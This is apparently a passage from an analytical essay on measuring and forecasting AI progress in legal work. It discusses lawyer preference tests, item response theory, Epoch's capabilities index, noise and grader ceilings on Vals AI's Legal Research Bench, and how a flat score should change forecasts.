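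But the method needs many judgments, because a single choice favored the higher-quality answer only 66.9% of the time. The better answers were also usually longer. Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer in 300 more pairs, had lawyers judge them, and estimated that about two-thirds of the preference above chance was associated with length. Longer answers may be better, because careful legal work covers more exceptions. But a model that only became wordier could seem to have improved, so testers should include some pairs in which the newer model's answer is shorter.

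A preference also doesn't show whether either answer is good enough to use. *SoK* (2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, points out that a preference alone gives no reasons, and that any grade based on it depends on which answers are being compared. Testers can reduce that dependence by including the same set of old answers in every round.

In Guha's LegalBench2, several expert attorneys give their preferences between pairs of responses. The tasks come from transactional work, litigation, legal education, civil legal aid, arbitration and other areas. Guha proposes a separate leaderboard for each attorney as one use of the data.

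Pooling the votes of lawyers who want different things can produce a flat result even when the model has changed. Suppose half of the lawyers want short memos and half want every risk covered, and a new model writes more thoroughly. The first group prefers the old model 70% of the time, and the second prefers the new one 70% of the time, so the pooled result is a tie. Separate leaderboards for the two groups would show that the model has become better for some lawyers and worse for others.

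It is unclear how often lawyers really disagree. In JudgmentBench, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time, but the lawyers usually saw different versions of the answers. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports about 80% agreement in a double-blind check where a rubric guided the choice. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the material was different, but agreeing on a standard first probably increases agreement.

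### Giving both models a harder test

If a test is too easy, harder questions will separate the models. But scores on two different tests aren't comparable unless something links them, and the simplest link is a set of questions that appear in both. Item response theory provides the arithmetic. In its two-parameter version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

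Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance is 50%. The slope a, often called discrimination, determines how quickly the chance rises with ability.

Suppose the old test has 100 easy questions and 100 medium ones. The new test has the same medium questions, but 100 hard ones in place of the easy ones. The old model took only the old test, and the new model took only the new one.

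| Model | Easy | Medium (shared) | Hard | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 88% | 50% | not taken | 69% |
| New | not taken | 73% | 50% | 61.5% |

The new model has the lower total, but it did much better on the medium questions, which both models took. We can put everything on one scale by setting a to 1 for every question and the difficulty of the easy questions to 0. The old model scored 88% on the easy questions, so its ability is 2, since 1/(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88. It got half of the medium questions right, so their difficulty is also 2. The new model scored 73% on the medium questions, which puts its ability one unit higher, at 3. It got half of the hard questions right, so their difficulty is also 3.

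According to the formula, the new model would have scored about 95% on the easy questions, and the old one about 27% on the hard ones. The same one-unit improvement raises the score by 7 points on the easy questions and 23 on the hard ones, so a test made up only of easy questions would have made progress look slow. With 100 shared questions, the standard error of the one-unit improvement is about 0.3 units.

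Linking fails if the shared questions have become easier for the new model alone, for example because they leaked into its training data. The formula also assumes that a strong enough model will get every question right, which isn't true when the answer key is wrong. A question with a wrong key looks extremely hard, or has a slope near zero because better models do no better on it. A near-zero slope is a useful warning sign of a wrong key.

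Testers can also adjust for lenient and strict judges. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a general reasoning test from Meta, added a leniency term for each of five LLM judges, whose raw scores differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. After the adjustment, each judge alone placed every model within three ranks of its position under all five. But each judge has a single leniency value, so the adjustment can't correct for a judge that is stricter with one model than with another.

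### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, uses the same formula to combine whole benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) treated each benchmark as one question with a difficulty and a slope, and linked the benchmarks through models that had taken several of them. The resulting Epoch Capabilities Index has no maximum score, and its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index currently covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

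How much a model appears to improve depends partly on the benchmark's slope, which is how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on Epoch's index would go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of machine learning tasks.

If two models tie on a legal test and the newer one is well ahead on the index, AI in general has kept improving and the tie needs a more specific explanation. But the index can't show whether legal ability has improved, because it gives each model a single number, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully captures a model's capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one general dimension accounts for about half of the variation in benchmark scores,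 so a model can be strong overall and weak in one field.

A model's overall ranking can differ from its ranking in a particular field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the general index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra 167 to 164.

Epoch also publishes versions of the index for math, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the results can't show long-term trends within a field. A version for law therefore wouldn't reveal a plateau, though it could show a sudden jump or one company's models moving ahead of the rest.

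### Varying the harness and the effort

Both models should run in at least two harnesses and at several effort levels. If the newer model pulls ahead only with a longer time limit or better tools, the original setup was limiting its score. The choice of harness can change scores substantially. For example, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the makers of ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the ARC-AGI series, as reporting that Astra scored 63% in one harness and 99% in another.

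Reasoning effort also affects a model's measured ability. In Patel and colleagues' study, several model families gained 0.6 to 0.9 units of ability between their lowest and highest reasoning settings, as much as or more than the gaps between neighboring families. Testers can compare two models at equal cost, which is closer to what a buyer needs, or each at its best setting, which is a better test of whether capability has plateaued.

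### Legal Research Bench: five models within two questions

The top scores on Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) are unusually close. All results come from 208 private questions, so the scores on the November 5 leaderboard can be converted to whole numbers of questions.

| Model | Developer | Score | Questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 55.77% | 116 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | Meta | 55.29% | 115 |
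| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 55.29% | 115 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 55.29% | 115 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 54.81% | 114 |

In one sample question, a Virginia trucking company leases two refrigerated trailers through a finance company. The trailers break down, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the trucking company stops paying. The model has to research whether it may stop, and whether the finance company is responsible for the defects. (The answer to both is no.)

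Practicing attorneys wrote the questions, reference answers and rubrics for *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The rubrics average 9.4 criteria each. Models can search the web and case law for up to three hours per question. A single LLM judge, GPT-5.4, grades the answers, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion and its cited sources check out.

**Noise.** The five leaders' scores are too close for the test to rank them reliably. Drozdov and colleagues compared 13 earlier models on the full collection of 413 questions, and only two of the 12 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking differed significantly. The top two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, got different results on 91 questions, or 22%. If two of today's leaders also differ on 22% of the 208 questions, or about 46, one would need to pass about 13 more than the other for the gap to be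 significant. The gap between first and fifth place is two questions. The true difference between those two models could be from about 5 percentage points in Argon's favor to 7 in Carbon's.

Adding questions would help detect smaller gaps, but only slowly. Each question took about four attorney-hours to build, so doubling the test set would take more than 800 hours, and gaps of less than about 4.5 points would still be undetectable.

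The near-tie is also between models that three companies offered at the same time, so it doesn't show a plateau over time. Opus 4.8, the best of the earlier models, passes 91 of the same 208 questions. The current leader passes 25 more, which is too large a difference to be due to chance.

Nobody has published an estimate of this test's ceiling, the score that flawless work would get. The five leading models might be near it, but their results by area of law suggest otherwise. Gemini 4 Carbon passes 60% of the criminal law questions and Fable 5.1 only 39%, while Fable 5.1 leads in business law by 63% to 47%. If a ceiling near 56% were holding both models back, they should be failing mostly the same questions. However, there are only 57 criminal and 43 business questions, so some of the difference between the models is luck.

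The judge's mistakes are another reason to measure the ceiling. Drozdov and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's grades with the majority view of three attorneys on 341 criteria. GPT-5.4 failed 7.0% of the criteria when the attorneys had passed them, or about 10% of those the attorneys passed. If such mistakes were independent, flawless work would pass all nine criteria in a rubric only 38% of the time. Five models score above 54%, so the mistakes must cluster in certain answers or be rarer on most questions. The check covered 45 answers to 15 questions, too few to tell which.

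Source checking may lower the ceiling a little further. In 4.3% of the earlier models' runs, the answer met every criterion but failed because a cited link was invalid or didn't lead to the claimed authority. At that rate, about nine answers to 208 questions would fail this way. An answer that cites an invented case deserves to fail, but mistyping the link to a real case is a much smaller fault.

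The most useful next step would be to have GPT-5.4 grade the attorneys' own 208 answers. The answers and rubrics already exist, so this would take only about 2,000 criterion verdicts. If the attorneys score around 60%, the leading models are close to the highest score this grader will give, and future scores will level off even if models keep improving. Vals AI would then need to fix the grader or the rubrics. If the attorneys score around 95%, models can still gain about 80 more questions, and a ceiling can't explain the near-tie.

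In that case, lawyers should read the questions that the leading models fail. If Carbon and Argon overlap as much as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did, they share about 70 failures on the 208 questions, and all five models share somewhat fewer. If most of those failures are real mistakes of the same kind, such as missing the controlling case, they would show a shared weakness worth tracking in the next models.

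**Effort and time limits.** Some newer models do worse than the ones they replaced. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 105 questions against 115 for Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra passes 82 against 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first drop could easily be noise. The second is about 2.6 standard errors if the two models differ on 22% of the questions, so it is harder to dismiss as noise.

The setup is a plausible cause in both cases. GPT-6 Astra used only a fifth as many tokens per question as GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5.5 averaged 1 hour 52 minutes per question, so some of its runs may have hit the three-hour limit. That limit hardly affected the 13 earlier models, which finished 95% of their runs within about 50 minutes.

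Access to tools can also create or remove a gap between models. In Drozdov and colleagues' study, Opus 4.8 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by 22 points with tools, but the gap was 2 points when both had to answer without them.

Other evidence suggests that GPT-6 Astra did improve. It scores 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch's index, and on OpenAI's launch page, Harvey's head of applied research calls it "a significant quality improvement" on complex legal tasks. But the index isn't specific to law, and the quotation is a customer's testimonial.

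Vals AI could rerun GPT-6 Astra with a budget closer to GPT-5.6 Sol's. If it then passed more than 100 questions, low effort would be the likely cause of the drop. If it stayed near 82, lawyers could compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. A clear preference for Astra would mean the grader or the all-pass rule is failing to register an improvement, while a preference for Sol would mean Astra is worse at this kind of legal research, despite ranking higher on the index.

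## What each explanation implies for forecasts

Forecasters often have to predict before anyone has run these checks, and the simplest method is to extrapolate from a test's past scores. This works badly when the test's ceiling is unknown, even if every score is accurate.

### Two scores, many growth curves

On Vals AI's LegalBench leaderboard, a Gemini 2.5 Pro model from March 2025 has 84.32%, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has 88.56%. A common way to extend scores like these is to fit an S-shaped curve that levels off as it approaches a ceiling L:

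s = L / (1 + e^(−θ))

Here s is the score and θ is the model's ability. Solving for θ gives

θ = ln(s / (L − s))

This is the log-odds scale, which compares the points a model gets with the points it could still gain. If L is 100%, ability rose by 0.36 in 15 months, from 1.682 to 2.047. A score of 95% requires an ability of 2.944. At the same pace, a model would reach that score about 37 months after Fable 5, in mid-2029.

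If L is 90%, ability rose by 1.42 units, from 2.698 to 4.119. That gain is about four times as large, and no model would ever reach 95%.

| Assumed ceiling | Gain in ability | Predicted score, September 2027 | Date of a 95% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36 | 91.8% | mid-2029 |
| 96% | 0.50 | 91.3% | 2031 |
| 92% | 0.85 | 90.5% | never |
| 90% | 1.42 | 89.6% | never |

All four curves pass exactly through both scores, so we can't tell from the scores which ceiling is right. Another score wouldn't help much either, because the predictions for September 2027 are only about 2 points apart and sampling error could hide much of that difference. Having lawyers review the questions that the best models miss would reveal more about the ceiling than another year of scores.

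Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, also objects to the choice of curve. The S-shaped curve is a convention that determines how much ability each extra point represents. Other curves can fit the same scores and give gains of different sizes, so Lewis argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are.

The LegalBench forecast depends less on the choice of curve than on the assumed ceiling. With the ceiling, L, at 100%, using a curve based on the normal distribution changes the forecast time to a 95% score from 37 months to 34. But Lewis's objection limits the "four times as much" comparison, which holds only on the log-odds scale.

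### How far a flat score should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that models have stopped improving at legal work, and then two successive models get the same score on a test. If the test is near its ceiling, a tie is likely either way. Say it is 95% likely if models have plateaued and 80% likely if they are still improving. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of a plateau of

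0.20 × 0.95 / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 23%

so the tie barely changes the forecast. On a test with plenty of room, enough questions and a sound grader, improving models might tie only 10% of the time. The same calculation then gives 70%.

The right response to a tie also depends on its cause.

| Explanation | What the forecaster should do | Likely error from extending the flat line |
|---|---|---|
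| Sampling noise | Widen the range and keep most of the earlier trend | Either direction |
| Saturation from easy questions | Change to a harder test | Underestimate |
| Errors in the answer key | Estimate the ceiling and correct the scores | Underestimate |
| Grader error | Have experts regrade both models and correct the scores | Usually an underestimate |
| Scoring rule | Forecast single criteria, then convert | Underestimate |
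| Harness | Rerun both models in a better one | Underestimate |
| Capability plateau | Lower the expected rate of progress | None, unless progress restarts |

If noise explains the apparent plateau, the forecast should be at least as uncertain as the data. For example, a forecaster who relies on the Maryland exams shouldn't give a range for the next model's gain that is narrower than the study's confidence interval.

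Following whichever model tops a leaderboard adds a bias. If five equally good models each had a standard error of 4 points, roughly as on LAB, and their errors were independent, the highest score would be almost 5 points too high on average. The top model's successor probably won't gain as much from chance, so it could be better and still get the same score.

Saturation adds uncertainty mainly to the high side of a forecast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a human expert would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year.

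METR soon estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative. But METR's test was nearly saturated, so the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Doubts about the answer key limit the probability a forecaster can give to very high scores. A forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance that LegalBench's ceiling is below 95% can give at most a 40% chance that a model will ever score 95% through correct reasoning, however fast AI improves.

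An overly strict grader imposes a similar limit. If a tester replaces the grader partway through a series, as Vals AI did with CaseLaw, the forecaster has to get the old answers regraded or start a new series.

Under all-pass scoring, it is better to forecast the error rate and calculate the all-pass rate from it. Gemini 4 Argon misses 3.7% of LAB's criteria and completes 27.1% of the tasks. If its successor made half as many errors, clustered in the same way, it would complete about 52% of the tasks, because halving a small error rate has about the same effect as taking the square root of the all-pass rate (√0.271). Its criterion pass rate would rise by less than 2 points. If 1 of the 3.7 points comes from false fails that a better model can't avoid, halving the rest would raise the all-pass rate to only about 44%.

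A better harness usually raises a score once. The Stanford students' legal harness added 29 points to Qwen3.5-9B's criterion pass rate, but extrapolating from that gain would wrongly predict a similar one from the next version.

Only a capability plateau is a reason to expect slower progress, and only in the skills that have stopped improving. Even then, progress can restart. Akhtar and colleagues point out that a test on which the top models are stuck can start to separate them again after a change in how models work, such as reasoning or tool use.

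### When rising scores mislead

Models can also gain points by learning what a rubric rewards. Suppose a developer trains a model on public rubrics and its criterion pass rate rises from 60% to 80%. Suppose also that lawyers who read the work blind find that only 8 of those 20 points reflect better legal work. The other 12 come from habits such as listing every figure and citing every document. A forecaster who expects another 20 points from the next model will overestimate its legal ability.

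These habits can also create a false plateau later. Once a model lists every figure, it can't gain those points again. If its legal work keeps improving at the same rate, its score will next rise by 8 points instead of 20, which looks like a slowdown.

Leaked answers also cause overestimates and can keep scores rising after models have stopped improving. In either case, the forecaster can check whether the gain also shows up on new tasks that experts grade differently.

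### Measures that are still rising

In November 2026, METR and OpenAI published evidence of fast progress outside law. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and estimated that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give values between 1.1 and 2.9.

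The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says one possible explanation is that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

Part of the acceleration is visible only in unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out. Public legal leaderboards include only released models, so they lag behind the models developers have internally.

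OpenAI studied tasks that its own researchers had given to AI agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

The assumed ceiling matters much less for these scores than for LegalBench's, because they are far below it. The rise from 23% to 46% is a gain of 1.05 log-odds units with a ceiling of 100%, and 1.11 with a ceiling of 90%. Tests with scores in this range are better for forecasting, because a mistake about the ceiling then has little effect on the forecast.

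OpenAI's figures have a different problem because the mix of tasks changed. Suppose agents complete 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the success rate is 35%. If they learn to make 80% of the tasks they delegate easy ones, the rate rises to 50% without any improvement in the agents. A shift like this may account for some of the measured gain, though better agents probably account for some of it too.

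### Does progress on checkable tasks carry over to law?

There are good reasons to expect some of the progress in research and code to carry over to legal work. Much legal work is finding facts in a large set of files, keeping track of them and writing them up accurately, which is similar to what a coding agent does in a large program. The gains on LAB, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's over GPT-6 Astra, also came while models were improving at research and code. OpenAI's tasks are real assignments that researchers chose to delegate, so progress isn't limited to tidy test questions.

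AI may also speed up the research that leads to better legal models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers perhaps ten times as productive to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra writes that if each speedup leads to further speedups, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Developers with that much research capacity could build better graders and training tasks for law, which are scarce now.

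The main evidence against much carryover comes from tasks that require judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest capability tests, which include longer and more open-ended tasks than before. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In another, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Lawyers do something similar when they decide which points belong in a brief.

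Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. An extrapolation from benchmark scores suggests that by September, the best models could complete 26.7-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure implied by OpenAI's internal data, which would be about 12 minutes. The internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts Naam compares it with.

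Part of that gap could be another ceiling effect. As Naam acknowledges, some real assignments may be impossible because the instructions are unclear or a file is missing. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, agents would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. But impossible tasks alone probably can't explain a gap this large.

A task's suitability for AI depends on more than how easy it is to check. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, even though engineers can test code. Success rates on legal tasks could vary just as much.

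On this evidence, progress on checkable tasks is a reasonable guide to how fast models will improve at document review, due diligence and other work that depends on finding and organizing facts. It is a much weaker guide to how fast their legal judgment will improve. Forecasts of legal judgment should allow for much slower progress and rely more on blind comparisons by lawyers than on general AI trends.

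### What legal scores say about AI and the professions

Some forecasts cover more than one test. For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) when AI will outperform highly skilled professionals. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

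The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets a demanding milestone. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of that professional's economically useful non-physical tasks. It can cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The milestone is reached when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

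The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of a 40% chance by 2050, rising above 50% only in the late 2050s. Quoting 2050 without the condition that it happens at all makes the experts sound more confident than they were.

A legal test score is weak evidence about this milestone. LegalBench covers a small part of what lawyers do, and its scores don't show how a lawyer at the 90th percentile would perform. Even a model that outperformed such lawyers in all their work would meet the standard in only one occupation.

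Because the definition requires success in every occupation, evidence of a plateau in law would affect the forecast more than evidence of progress. A confirmed plateau in legal judgment would make the forecast date later, even if AI surpassed people at everything else. But a flat LegalBench score doesn't confirm a plateau, so it should hardly change the forecast.

The panel's near-term forecasts may have been too cautious. In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected models to reach eight hours in 2030. If the time horizon doubled every four months from the Mythos result, the pace on METR's original chart, models would reach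 eight hours by late October 2026.

That calculation treats each doubling of task length as equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises nearly steadily with each doubling, which makes the assumption more reasonable for the step from three hours to eight.

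Software tasks with clear answers are a small part of the milestone, so none of this shows that 2050 is too late a forecast. But the survey predates METR's findings at Anthropic, and some panelists might now give earlier dates.

### A forecast question that a faulty test can't decide

Consider the question "Will any model score 95% on LegalBench by the end of 2029?" Two forecasters could agree completely about how fast AI is improving and still give opposite answers, because one thinks the ceiling is 100% and the other thinks it is 90%. A better question would ask lawyers to compare an old model with a new one:

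> By December 31, 2027, will a panel of lawyers prefer a newer AI model's work to Gemini 4 Argon's on at least 55% of 400 legal assignments?

The following terms would keep the result from depending on a flaw in the test:

- Practicing lawyers write the assignments in 2027 and keep them private. Each one specifies the jurisdiction and the date of the law that applies.
- The organizers choose the newer model from those on sale, using a separate pilot of 50 assignments. A lucky pilot score then can't count toward the result.
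- Both models work at their highest reasoning effort, with the same target length, in whichever of two harnesses suited them better in the pilot. The organizers rerun any attempt that a technical fault cuts short.
- Three lawyers read each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which, and choose the one they would rather send to a client. The majority decides. There is no rubric and no LLM judge.
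- If the lawyers find no material error in either answer, the organizers replace the assignment with a harder one.
- The organizers add 40 pairs in which one answer is a copy of the other with a serious legal mistake. If the panel chooses the sound answer in fewer than 36 of them, the question is void.

The rule about replacing easy assignments is needed because even a comparison can have a ceiling. If both models did flawless work, the lawyers would choose between them at random or by taste, and the newer model would win close to 50% of the time however much it had improved.

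With 400 assignments, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. The chance of a "yes" would be about 2% if the two models were equally good, and about 98% if lawyers really preferred the newer model 60% of the time.

The study would be expensive because it would take about 2,200 hours of lawyers' time, assuming four hours to write each assignment and half an hour for each lawyer to read a pair. The organizers would also need access to Gemini 4 Argon in late 2027, when Google may have retired it. They could save its answers now, but the lawyers would then have to write the assignments a year earlier and keep them secret for longer.

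A "no" would make it very unlikely that lawyers' true rate of preference for the newer model is 60% or more, so a forecaster could reasonably lower the expected rate of progress in law. It wouldn't prove that models had stopped improving, because lawyers might still prefer the newer model 53% of the time.
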